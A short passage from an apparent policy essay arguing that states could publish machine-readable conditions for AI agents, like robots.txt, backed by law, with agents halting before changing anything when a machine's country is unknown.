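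The last objection is that no government can respond in time to software that reaches many states in seconds. This rules out case-by-case permission and deadlines for commercial agents, but it is a much weaker objection to standing permission, because software can read published rules just as quickly. Since 1994, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell search engines' crawlers which pages not to visit. States could publish their conditions in a similar form.

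Crawlers obey robots.txt only if their owners choose to, so a state's conditions for agents would need to be backed by law. An agent that can't tell which country a machine is in can't look up that country's conditions. In that case, it should be free to read public pages but stop before it changes anything. Agents that stop will fail at some tasks, and their developers will lose customers to companies whose agents continue, unless the developers' home states impose the same rule on all of these companies.
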